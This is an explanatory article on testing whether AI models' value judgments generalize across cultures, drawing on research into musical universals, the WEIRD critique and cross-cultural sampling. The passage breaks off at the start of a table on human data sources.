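# Testing whether AI models' value judgments generalize across cultures: lessons from research on musical universals

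## What is tested, and what music research offers

A value judgment is a claim about what is good, right, acceptable or advisable, rather than about facts. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give such judgments to people worldwide, although most models learned mainly from English text. Researchers use cross-cultural tests to find out whether a judgment that seems sound in one society also seems sound in another.

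Suppose a user in Lagos and a user in Boston each ask the same model whether to marry the person their family has found for them. In both cases, the person is educated, financially secure and from a good family, but the user feels nothing when they meet. The user's relatives say that feelings come later, and have started planning the wedding.

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a dilemma of this kind and nine others in early 2026. The American version named no country, and one Nigerian version added the sentence "I am from Nigeria." All three models leaned strongly towards personal choice on the arranged marriage. Averaged over ten countries, their advice on it was about 1.8 points more individualist, on a scale from 1 to 5, than survey answers from those countries would suggest. That figure is rough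 because the survey question behind it was not about arranged marriage. The lean does not show that the advice was bad. The user in Lagos may want the same advice that the user in Boston gets, and Jeripity Venkata states that the study did not measure what users in those countries want.

### Where a model's judgments come from

A language model first learns to predict text. Training gives it a passage, has it estimate what comes next, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the real continuation more probable. To predict the next line of an advice column well, the model has to reproduce the kind of advice such columns give, so it learns judgments about subjects like marriage without anyone writing rules for them.

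The choice of training text is therefore the first way a dominant culture can shape a model. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) cites a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people, almost half the world, had no internet access in 2023. Those people wrote little of the text that models learn from. Jeripity Venkata suggests that English advice writing in particular (self-help books, relationship forums, therapy transcripts) is heavily individualist, which is plausible, though the study did not measure it.

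Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it further to follow human preferences or written principles, and the result is called an aligned model. They usually begin with example answers, which the model learns to imitate. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed small open models of the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through this training, asking them 550 questions at intervals on topics such as immigration and abortion. The example answers quickly set most of the models' stances. When one Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, moved towards supporting immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality came from GPT-3.5,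 which had written the answers in WildChat, so one model may have passed its habits to another without anyone intending it.

The next stage is training on preferences. Human raters see two answers to a question and pick the better one, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves the values unstated and passes on the raters' biases. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the raters for one Anthropic model were mostly North Americans who roughly matched the US census. A rater who finds "follow your heart" more helpful than "listen to your parents" could make the model more likely to give the first kind of advice.

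It is less clear how much preference training changes a model's values. Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference data mostly changed them little, because the two answers in a pair tended to express nearly the same values, so choosing between them conveyed almost no information about values. When the researchers built pairs whose answers expressed sharply different values, the models' values did shift. For these small models, then, the choice of example answers probably mattered more than the raters did. It is unknown whether that holds for the large commercial models.

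Some developers also use written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model revises its own answers using a document of principles, trains on the revisions, and then trains on AI feedback based on the same document. Beltoft and colleagues think the advantage of this method is that people can read, cite and argue with the document. Readers can also check it for cultural assumptions. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) reprints principles from an early constitution for Claude. One favours "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", which echoes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Another tries to look beyond the West by favouring the response least likely to offend people from a "less industrialized, rich, or capitalistic nation or culture", but this wording defines other cultures by what they have less of.

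*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with 90 countries on 55 survey questions, chosen because countries disagree on them. The model's answers correlated best with those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand; the United States ranked fourteenth. On most questions, the model's answers fell outside the range of the national averages. A model can easily do this by picking the end option every time, because some citizens always disagree and a national average therefore seldom reaches the end of a scale. Pourdavood suspects that the constitution codified an existing bias, but the study cannot confirm this because the model had also been through other kinds of training.

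### The WEIRD critique

Psychologists faced a version of this problem before chatbots existed. In *The Weirdest People in the World*, a draft of an article published the following year, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2009) coined the label WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, the populations that most psychology has studied. They cited a count of subjects in leading journals of six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, which found that some 96% came from Western industrialized countries, which held 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. In the leading journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates.

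A narrow sample does little harm if people hardly vary in what is being studied, or if the sample sits near the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues argued that researchers could assume neither. One of their examples is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In the 1960s a team measured the illusion in 16 societies by finding how much longer one line had to be before the two looked the same. For American undergraduates, it had to be about a fifth longer. San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. The result was awkward for psychology because the Americans, its standard subjects, were at the extreme end of the range and differed significantly from every other society in the study.

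The WEIRD critique is narrower than its reputation. Henrich and colleagues expected that a full count would find many similarities between peoples, but they argued that data from one part of the world cannot separate the shared traits from the local ones. They left personal values out of their review because psychologists already expected those to differ between societies. Their warning against treating one group as the default also applies to language models. If the training texts, the raters and the people who wrote the principles come mostly from one part of the world, the model may present that region's answer as simply the sensible one, even though it may be unusual worldwide.

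### How the question reached language models

In 2023 several teams gave models survey questions and compared their answers with those of people in many countries. Durmus and colleagues, at Anthropic, used 2,556 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs about religion, family and politics. For each question they compared the probability the model gave each option with the share of people who chose it. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They could also be far more one-sided than those from any of these countries. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

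Atari, Henrich and colleagues explicitly applied the WEIRD critique to AI. They gave OpenAI's GPT the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of people in 65 nations. GPT's answers resembled a country's less as that country's cultural distance from the United States grew, with a correlation of -0.70 (a perfect inverse relation would be -1).

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues used only ten questions but covered 107 countries and territories. In the 2024 journal version, they placed five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on an established map of world values. One axis runs from concern with survival to self-expression, the other from traditional to secular values. All five models fell nearest the English-speaking and Protestant European countries; GPT-4o was closest to Finland and farthest from Jordan. Tao and colleagues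 suggested several possible causes, including the English wording of the questions, and warned that survey answers may not predict what a model does in ordinary conversation.

Later work supports the direction of these findings more than their precision. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, December 2025) found that most of eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, still leaned towards the United States when the question named no culture. But *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) showed with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that trivial changes, such as reversing the order of the options, often shifted answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

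*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) then repeated the mapping with twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, between May and July 2026. The ten models that answered enough questions all landed on the self-expression side of the map. Yet changing the tone of the instructions moved one model as far as the distance between some countries. In 42% of model-question pairs, the combined effect of random variation and rewording was larger than the differences between models.

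Nguyen and Ahmad also question the usual explanation that the training text is responsible, because three Chinese Qwen models fell on the same side as the Western ones. By contrast, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* that Western models put autonomy first, while Chinese models put harmony first. Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, which may explain part of the disagreement. The dominant culture in a model need not be Western, and the test itself can introduce cultural bias.

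### Why music is a useful guide

Music researchers have dealt with this kind of problem for longer. There is no answer key for whether a chord is pleasant, so they depend on listeners' responses and have to decide which listeners to ask. Evaluating advice about a marriage poses much the same problem.

The field also made large claims early. Jacoby, Margulis and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Cultural Work in Music Cognition*, recount that comparative musicologists in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries tried to find universal features of music. Ethnomusicologists later turned against comparison, founded their own society in 1955 and treated cultural relativism as an axiom. Psychologists of music kept opening papers by saying that music is everywhere, often without evidence. They took their participants almost entirely from WEIRD societies and their materials usually from Western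 music, and they studied things, such as harmonic progressions, that mattered mainly in the West. A test of a language model can likewise go wrong in the people it uses for comparison, in its questions, or in a concept like "individualism" that fits some societies better than others.

Researchers later ran experiments in the field, including a study of chord preferences in Bolivia and one of rhythm in 15 countries. Comparative work has supported some generalizations and challenged others. For instance, a regular beat predominates in most of the world's music, but drummers in Mali divide the beat unevenly, which existing theories of rhythm do not easily explain. Applying outsiders' categories also caused problems. Many foreigners hear the Muslim call to prayer as music, though Muslims generally do not class it that way.

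### Where the comparison is weak

Jacoby and colleagues apply the WEIRD critique to music, and Atari and colleagues apply it to language models. The step from music to models is an analogy and should not be relied on too heavily.

The spread in the answers of a thousand Nigerians shows how Nigerians disagree. Atari and colleagues drew a thousand answers per question from GPT, but these all came from one system, so their spread shows only how its output varies, and there is no minority of respondents to interview. A model's output may hardly vary at all. Pourdavood put each question to Claude five times at the highest randomness setting, and of the 47 questions with more than one usable answer, 40 drew the same answer every time.

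The training text also describes the cultures a tester wants to use for comparison, and quite possibly the published surveys too, whereas villagers in a music study have not read the research on how they respond to unfamiliar chords. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as an average person born and living in Jordan, its distance from Jordan on the map fell from 4.10 to 0.36, so ignorance of Jordanian values cannot explain its usual answers. (The same instruction for Finland increased the distance from 0.20 to 2.43.) Field researchers in music can look for listeners who have heard little Western music, but nobody can do the equivalent with a finished model.

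The deepest difference between musical preferences and moral judgments is that a person making a moral judgment claims to be correct. Two people who like different chords do not contradict each other. But if one says that a daughter must obey her parents about marriage and the other says she need not, at least one of them seems to be mistaken, or at least both will think so. A survey can show how many people hold each view, but not which view is right.

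Beltoft and colleagues face this problem in proposing a constitution for a Danish model. They would treat commitments grounded in human rights as fixed, and mark a provision as contested only if the disagreement survives informed deliberation, belongs to a group rather than to scattered individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. Only part of the arranged marriage case falls under the fixed commitments. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights requires the free and full consent of both spouses, so a model that tells the user in Lagos that refusal is allowed has a basis beyond Western taste. The Declaration does not settle whether to refuse a suitable person for lack of an emotional connection.

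## Deciding what "generalizes" means

The claim that a model's values generalize across cultures could mean that the model gives everyone the same advice, or that people everywhere find its advice reasonable. These claims need different tests, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Testers therefore have to state which claim they are testing before they choose countries or write questions. Research on music shows the confusion that results otherwise, since two large studies of universals reached results that seem to conflict but mostly do not.

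### Kinds of universal

An absolute universal is a trait that every known society has, such as language. A near-universal is one that most societies have and a few lack, such as the ability to make fire. A statistical universal has exceptions but appears across regions far more often than expected by chance, and researchers have to choose the cutoff. A conditional universal links one trait to another. For example, languages that put the verb before the object tend to have prepositions. A moral example might be that people judge the neglect of parents more harshly wherever the old have no pensions.

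A single counterexample refutes an absolute universal, but no sample can prove one. If 5% of the world's societies lacked a trait, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them about one time in 20.

These categories record how many societies have a trait, but not how similar the trait is in each. In 2005, the psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine, who later co-wrote the WEIRD critique, proposed a finer scale. They treated psychological processes as mental tools and asked whether people in every culture have a given tool, use it for the same purpose, and use it equally readily.

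An accessibility universal meets all of these conditions. A plausible musical example is hearing that a song has sped up. A moral example might be the judgment that hurting a small child for fun is wrong, which people anywhere would presumably reach immediately.

A functional universal is a tool that people everywhere use for the same purpose, though some use it much more readily than others. *Universality and diversity in human song* (Mehr, Singh and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which Mafa listeners in Cameroon, who had heard little Western music, rated happy, sad and fearful Western pieces somewhat as Canadians did. This would fit a functional universal if the Mafa rely on the same cues as Canadians but less readily. A moral example is that people in many societies will give up money to punish someone who shares unfairly, but they do so far more often in some societies than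 in others.

An existential universal is a tool that everyone has but cultures use for different purposes. For example, two notes very close in pitch make a rough, beating sound that most Western choirs try to avoid but singers in some Balkan traditions seek out. Shame may be a moral example, if it stops people from boasting in one society and from walking away from a fight in another.

A nonuniversal tool is one that some cultures lack altogether, such as reading a musical score. Another example is the judgment that copying a song without permission wrongs its composer, which makes little sense without some notion of copyright.

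Norenzayan and Heine made their scale for human minds, so using it to plan a test of a language model is an analogy. It still helps identify a common mistake, which is to assume that people who share values will make the same judgments. Families in Lagos and Boston may both believe that people should consent to their own marriages and that parents deserve a hearing, yet weigh the two very differently. A survey question such as "Is consent important?" would then show agreement, even though the families might give opposite advice.

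### Two attempts to count musical universals

By 2015, scholars had proposed up to 70 musical universals. That year, a team of researchers coded 304 recordings from the *Garland Encyclopedia of World Music*, covering nine regions of the world, for the presence or absence of 32 features. No feature was an absolute universal, but 18 were statistical universals, meaning they were common in all nine regions. These included a regular beat, scales of seven or fewer notes, short phrases, the use of words, and performance in groups. Societies share ancestors and borrow from each other, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The team used family trees of languages to allow for this, which is known as Galton's problem.

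This count used the recording as its unit, so a single song without a regular beat rules out the beat as an absolute universal, even if the same society has hundreds of songs with a beat. Opera recitative and the slow opening of a North Indian classical performance both lack a regular beat, although most music in both cultures has one.

One of the 18 features was that most performers were male in every region. The team found no known biological reason for this and attributed it largely to restrictions on women, because women perform as much as men, or more, where those restrictions no longer exist. A moral judgment could also be widespread for a bad reason, which should worry anyone who hopes to use universals as a moral standard.

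Mehr and colleagues objected that the 2015 count used an unrepresentative sample of recordings, included features so ambiguous that coders disagreed about them, and covered how music sounds but not when people make it. They built two collections of their own to address these problems.

The written collection covers 60 traditional societies, one drawn roughly at random from each of 60 cultural clusters. The researchers searched about 45 million words of anthropologists' reports on them and found 4,709 descriptions of singing. All 60 societies had songs. This is good evidence because nobody had picked the societies for their music. In a wider search of 315 societies, the reports mentioned music in 309, and other documents described music in the remaining six.

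The collection of field recordings contains dance songs, healing songs, love songs and lullabies from a roughly representative sample of mostly small-scale societies. A song's sound helped predict which of the four kinds it was. Because the researchers searched for these four kinds, the collection can show what lullabies have in common but not that everyone sings them.

The most useful result for a tester of language models concerns variation. Mehr and colleagues scored the written descriptions on how formal, how lively and how religious the singing was. On each of these dimensions, the variance within a typical society was about six times the variance between societies. Knowing which society a song came from would therefore account for only about a seventh of the total. The Kanuri had the least formal singing and the Akan the most religious, yet an event at the world average would not have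 seemed out of place in any of the societies. (The three dimensions captured only about 27% of the variation in the descriptions, so the ratio may not hold for the rest.)

Only surveys of people can settle whether moral views vary in the same proportion. Still, a test that compares a model with one average per country assumes that the average represents the people who live there, which would have been a poor assumption for music.

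Patrick Savage, the musicologist who led the 2015 count, reviewed the paper before publication and later posted a version of his report as *Public peer review of "A natural history of song"*. He praised the new analyses and recommended publication once the researchers had dealt with various problems. The final version fixed some of them, for example by reporting how reliable its transcriptions into Western notation were. Savage thought it still did too little to relate its results to earlier comparative work, correct for the shared history of societies, and define "music" and "universal".

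Mehr's team seems not to have published a direct reply, but their paper partly answers the criticism. Its 60 societies come from a list designed to keep them mostly independent of each other historically. The team also checked that shared regions or language families did not explain the similarity in the range of singing. For the meaning of "music", the paper refers readers to the anthropologists' own descriptions, which is a weaker answer because it leaves each anthropologist to decide what counted as a song. In 2021, other critics objected to how both Mehr's and Savage's groups had conceived of music in their theories of how it evolved.

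Savage's complaint about definitions explains why the two studies seem to disagree even though their results can both be true. Mehr and colleagues found music in 100% of societies because one song was enough for a society to count. The 2015 count found no absolute universals because it required a feature to be in every recording. The claim "the model's values are universal" is just as ambiguous. It could mean that every group contains some people who share them, or that nearly everyone does.

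### A capacity and a behavior

Many researchers took lullabies and dancing to be universal, partly because of the evidence in Mehr's paper. The anthropologist Manvir Singh, who co-wrote that paper, later helped to document an exception among the Northern Aché, an Indigenous people of Paraguay. In *Loss of dance and infant-directed song among the Northern Aché*, Singh and Hill (2025) drew on 122 months of fieldwork between 1977 and 2020 and found no evidence of dancing or of singing to infants. Northern Aché adults sing alone and on few kinds of occasion, apart from the church singing that missionaries introduced, according to UC Davis' *Study Suggests Dance and Lullabies Aren't Universal Human Behaviors*. Parents calm babies in other ways, such as the tickling shown in a photograph in ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025).

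The Northern Aché probably once had dance and lullabies. Singh and Hill point to evidence that both disappeared after the population shrank. The group also lost the ability to make fire, so people kept sticks burning instead. The neighboring Southern Aché, by contrast, play flutes and dance together.

As behaviors, then, lullabies and dancing are near-universals at most. The capacity for them could still be universal, since people may be able to do things that nobody around them does. Singh and Hill consider their findings compatible with a universal capacity. But the absence of a behavior cannot show that people have the capacity for it, and a researcher who attributes every exception to an unused capacity makes a claim that no evidence could refute. Playing lullabies to Northern Aché infants and seeing whether they calm down would provide better evidence.

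Language models show a similar gap between what they can do and what they do by default. GPT-4o could imitate an average Jordanian when Tao and colleagues told it to, but a tester can't infer from this imitation alone that the model will take Jordanian values into account whenever a Jordanian asks for advice.

### Four claims about a model

"Generalizes" could mean four things for a model. Consistency means that the model gives the same judgment whatever the user's language or stated culture. Prediction means that it correctly says how members of a given group would judge. Adaptation means that it changes its own advice to suit the user's culture. Acceptance means that members of a group who are shown the model's judgment and its reasons find them reasonable.

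Take the arranged marriage again, and imagine a model that tells every such user to call the wedding off, on the grounds that nobody should marry without love. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Claim | What testers do | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ask as a user in Lagos and as a user in Boston, in English and in Yoruba | The advice is the same each time | Pass |
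| Prediction | Ask the model what share of adults in Lagos would advise going ahead, then poll them | The model says 60%; the poll finds 63% | Pass |
| Adaptation | Check whether the family's view counts for more in the advice to Lagos | It does not | Fail |
| Acceptance | Show the advice and the reasons to adults in both cities | 85% in Boston find it reasonable, 35% in Lagos | Fail in Lagos |

This model can describe what people in Lagos think but doesn't use that in its advice. A model could also fail in the opposite way, by adapting its advice to a mistaken picture of the culture. For example, it could push the user in Lagos towards the wedding because of a stereotype about Nigerians that a poll would contradict.

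A model cannot both keep a judgment consistent across cultures and adapt it to each one. A developer who claims that a model does both must be referring to different questions, or to different parts of the answer, such as the verdict and how the model expresses it. A model can also be consistent without being much help, for example by telling every user "only you can decide."

Acceptance is possible in either case. Suppose the model still advises against the wedding but suggests that the user first talk to an aunt whom both families trust. More people in Lagos might find that reasonable, even though the verdict is the same. People can also accept advice they disagree with. A grandmother who would have said "go ahead" may still think the advice is sensible. For advice on personal matters, acceptance is probably the closest of the four to what people hope for when they say a model's values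 hold up across cultures. It is also the most expensive to test, because someone has to show the advice to people in each place.

The 2023 survey studies did not quite measure any of the four, because they mainly compared a model's default answers with those of people in each country. A close match may make acceptance more likely, but people can also reject advice from someone who shares their opinions or accept it from someone who does not. Jeripity Venkata's comparison of users who did and did not name their country came closer to testing adaptation.

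A complete claim also specifies which people it covers and what threshold it has to reach. One example is "In each of these twelve countries, at least 60% of adults find the advice reasonable," which a single country at 55% would refute. The same claim about "most of these countries" is weaker, and that result alone would not refute it. If the testers choose between the two claims after seeing the data, a pass is very weak evidence that the judgment generalizes.

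### Local values or constant ones

People who agree on these definitions can still disagree about which claim a model should satisfy. Some want models to match the values of the place where they are used. They can argue that the usual defaults come from a minority of the world's people, and that users have to live with the consequences of advice among their own relatives and neighbors. Others want at least some judgments held constant, above all those that protect people from the majority around them. They can add that a person who asks a chatbot about an arranged marriage may well have doubts about the local norm, and that repeating the majority's view to this person is a poor way to respect their culture.

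Separating facts from values resolves part of this dispute. If they refuse the match, the user in Lagos might lose the support of a whole family, while the user in Boston might face one awkward dinner. A model with the same values in both places could then reasonably give different advice. The hard cases are those where a local majority approves of something that hurts a person with less power.

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) gives an example from the World Values Survey. Asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, 91% of New Zealanders answered "never", as did GPT-3.5, but only 23% of people in Tajikistan gave that answer. If matching local values were the only aim, a model for Tajikistan should become more tolerant of wife-beating.

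Their study tested whether less WEIRD models give more answers that conflict with human rights. They put the survey's questions to five models, all now several generations old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, Qwen and BLOOM, an open model trained on text in 46 languages. For each question, they compared the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of human answers in each of 66 countries, using a measure based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They then ranked the countries by similarity to the model and checked how well this ranking matched rankings by Westernness, education, industry, wealth and democracy.

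To find conflicts with human rights, they had GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM compare each answer with each article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three models classified it as one. The table gives each tested model's correlation with Westernness and the percentage of its answers that violated each document.

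| Model | Correlation with Westernness | Universal Declaration | ASEAN declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4% more likely to violate human rights. This figure is the gap in percentage points between those models and GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. The rest of the table gives the conclusion much less support. Qwen was almost level with GPT-3.5 under the Universal Declaration, and BLOOM, the least WEIRD model, did slightly better than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters. GPT-4 did best throughout, but its WEIRD values may not be the reason,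 because it was also probably the most capable of the five models and its developer had trained it heavily on human preferences.

Some of the violations are clear. Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man, and GPT-3.5, despite its Western leanings, agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. But the judges also flagged GPT-4 and BLOOM for answering that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections. That answer is a claim about what happens, not a value judgment, and someone who deplores the practice could give the same answer.

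Two of the researchers checked a sample of 150 answers by hand, and the judges' verdicts matched the final human labels in 91% of cases. Most of the errors were on answers the two researchers had disagreed about, for example on whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbors violates anyone's rights. The method is therefore least reliable on contested questions, where accuracy matters most in a cross-cultural test.

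Another objection is that human rights are themselves a Western standard. No state voted against the Universal Declaration in 1948, but eight abstained, and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. The regional charters are a partial answer, because Zhou and colleagues find that they share the Declaration's core commitments to dignity and equality, although the African charter gives more weight to collective rights and the ASEAN and Arab documents to state sovereignty and local values. But governments wrote all of these documents, and a government's signature does not show that its citizens agree. The Tajik answers on wife-beating suggest that citizens' views can differ greatly from what their government has signed.

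Developers have to take a position on this whether or not the argument is settled. Anthropic's early constitution for Claude drew on both sides, referring to both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and non-Western cultures. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

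The new Spec also demands consistency while leaving room for adaptation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should respect firm safety boundaries, but they should also follow "relevant social and professional norms" and use conversations, memories and other context to work out what a person wants. An earlier version limited local adaptation, which could never override any principle above the level of a "guideline" except to comply with the law.

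The arranged marriage case is hard under the Spec. The family's expectations are presumably a relevant social norm, but the Spec also values human agency, which it describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model could take that as a reason to side with the user against the family, and so show the individualist lean that Jeripity Venkata measured. It could equally help the user understand what they would lose by refusing, and then support a decision to marry.

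In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI companies closely, went through the changes line by line and found the new version much like the old one in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

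## Choosing the cultures and the people

A claim such as "in each of these twelve countries, at least 60% of adults find the advice reasonable" depends on which countries the testers pick and which adults they ask. The easiest adults to recruit are university students and people who do paid tasks online. If students in Lagos and Boston have grown up with many of the same films, websites and songs, they may agree with each other about a marriage more than they agree with their own grandparents. A model could then pass in all twelve countries even though most people in some of them would reject its advice.

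In *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024) tested rhythm perception in 923 people from 39 groups across 15 countries, from students in Boston to villagers in the Bolivian Amazon. Much of the earlier evidence for universals of rhythm came from recordings that Western-trained researchers had annotated by ear, so the researchers' habits of hearing could have shaped the results. The team needed a task to show how people hear rhythm without making them choose between categories someone else had written.

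### Iterated reproduction

They used iterated reproduction, a procedure in which each response becomes the next stimulus, much as in the game of telephone. It works like this:

1. A computer picks three time intervals at random. They must add up to two seconds, and each must last at least 0.3 seconds.
2. The computer plays this pattern of clicks ten times in a row, and the listener taps along.
3. The computer averages the taps over the ten repetitions to find the three intervals that the listener actually produced.
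4. Those intervals become the next pattern, and the listener taps along again.
5. After five rounds, the computer stores the final pattern and starts again from a new random one.

Suppose the first pattern has intervals of 0.43, 0.62 and 0.95 seconds. A listener might tap 0.46, 0.57 and 0.97, then 0.49, 0.52 and 0.99, and finish very close to 0.5, 0.5 and 1. In whole numbers, that is the ratio 1:1:2. (These figures are invented.)

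A single error is weak evidence of a listener's bias, because it could be a slip of the finger. Slips shift the rhythm in all directions, while a bias shifts it the same way in every round. After enough rounds, the final rhythm depends on the listener's bias and hardly at all on the random starting rhythm.

Probability theory makes this more exact. Let p(x) be the listener's prior, meaning how likely they expect each rhythm x to be before hearing anything. A rhythm x leaves a noisy impression y, and the listener taps a rhythm x′ with the probability p(x′|y) that they now give it, having combined the impression with the prior. If the rhythms that enter a round already follow the prior, the rhythms that leave it do too:

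Σₓ Σᵧ p(x) p(y|x) p(x′|y) = Σᵧ p(y) p(x′|y) = p(x′)

The process therefore settles at the prior, which can be estimated from the end points of many runs with random starts. This assumes that the listener's expectations stay the same during the experiment. Earlier work with Americans found that five rounds were enough.

The drift could in principle come from how people tap the rhythm rather than how they hear it. However, American musicians and non-musicians had similar end points, even though the musicians tapped much more precisely. Americans who spoke the rhythm as repeated syllables also gave similar results to those who tapped it. Jacoby and colleagues still do not rule out some influence of movement.

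The procedure suits cross-cultural work because it needs few words and doesn't presuppose a result. A group with no preferred rhythms would have produced end points scattered evenly over all the possibilities. (Testers can run a similar loop on a language model by feeding each answer back as the next prompt.)

### Shared categories, local weights

In all 39 groups, the end points clustered, with more than 60% falling in a third of the space of possible rhythms. The clusters lay closer to small-integer ratios, such as 1:1:2 or 2:2:3, than chance would explain. Every group had clusters at 1:1:1, a steady beat, and at 1:1:2.

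The weight of other rhythms varied widely, often in line with local music. The rhythm 3:3:2 (long, long, short) was strongest among dancers from Sagele, a farming village in Mali. The team recorded the music these dancers usually dance to, and 46% of the excerpts featured that rhythm prominently. It was also strong among Uruguayan candombe drummers and New York jazz musicians, whose traditions have African roots. The Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon and Dong villagers in southwestern China had no peak at 3:3:2. Drummers in Bamako, Mali's capital, had a peak at 7:2:3, which is far from a simple ratio. They recognized the rhythm as the Maraka, a popular dance piece played at weddings.

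A researcher who tested only the 1:1:2 rhythm would have concluded that everyone hears rhythm the same way. Similarly, a survey could miss the difference between families in Lagos and Boston who share values but weigh them differently.

The American and British groups were near the middle of the range, whereas Americans had been at the extreme for the Müller-Lyer illusion. The team speculates that the two groups landed there because Western music has spread everywhere and mixed with local styles. Testers can't know in advance whether the Western group will be the outlier.

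### Students and online workers

Eight of the groups were university students from the United States, Bolivia, Uruguay, Britain, Turkey, Mali, South Korea and Japan. The researchers calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of end points for each pair of student groups, and for each pair among twelve non-student groups from the same countries. The student groups were closer to each other than the non-student groups were, by about one standard deviation (P = 0.004, d = 1.06).

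Three more groups, from the United States, Brazil and India, did the experiment online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They were also closer to each other than groups tested in person in the same countries were (P = 0.03, d = 1.46). This evidence is weaker, because three groups make only three pairs. Both the student and the online groups were closer to the Boston students than other groups were (P < 0.001 for students, P = 0.014 for online workers).

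Students are young, so age might have explained the result. The researchers repeated the analysis using only participants aged 20 to 40, and all of these differences remained. They also split each online group at age 35 and found no significant difference between the younger and older participants. They suggest that students and online workers are both exposed to global culture through income, the internet or the media. Consistent with this explanation, favorite music was more alike across countries among students than among non-students.

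Seven of the twelve non-student groups were musicians who specialized in a local style or in jazz. The Japanese and South Korean groups were themselves university students, studying traditional instruments. For several countries, then, the study compares students with specialists, so the gap between students and ordinary residents could be smaller than these figures suggest.

The three groups in Mali are the clearest example of variation a tester could miss. The drummers and the students both lived in Bamako, the dancers lived about 75 kilometers away, and all three groups spoke nearly the same languages. Yet their end points differed significantly, and the students gave the 3:3:2 rhythm much less weight than the other two groups did. The team found no significant difference between Japanese or South Korean students and American ones. A tester who recruited only students in Bamako, Tokyo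 and Boston would have covered three continents but missed most of the variation within Mali.

The online groups were narrow partly because of recruitment and screening. Participants had to speak English and use a laptop with an up-to-date Chrome browser. Of the 1,303 people who started the experiment, 131 completed it, and most of the others failed technical checks or dropped out early. The recruitment pool was also small, as the researchers estimate that Mechanical Turk had about 500 active workers a week in India and about 200 in Brazil.

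Students' moral judgments may not have converged in the same way. People pick up rhythms by listening, but they learn about marriage largely from their families, and four years at a university may not change those views much. The rhythm study still gives testers a reason to check whether their students are typical, and a way to do it.

### Who supplies the human data

Researchers judge language models against two main kinds of human data. Survey anchors are human survey results used as the standard for scoring a model's answers. Preference datasets record which of several model answers people liked best. Developers can also train models on preference datasets, so a narrow sample may affect both the model and the test.

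*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses a file that combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected new preference data for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, as did Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Zhang's team, based mainly at Meta, also commissioned a separate survey from the polling company YouGov.

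| Data | People | Route | Languages | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
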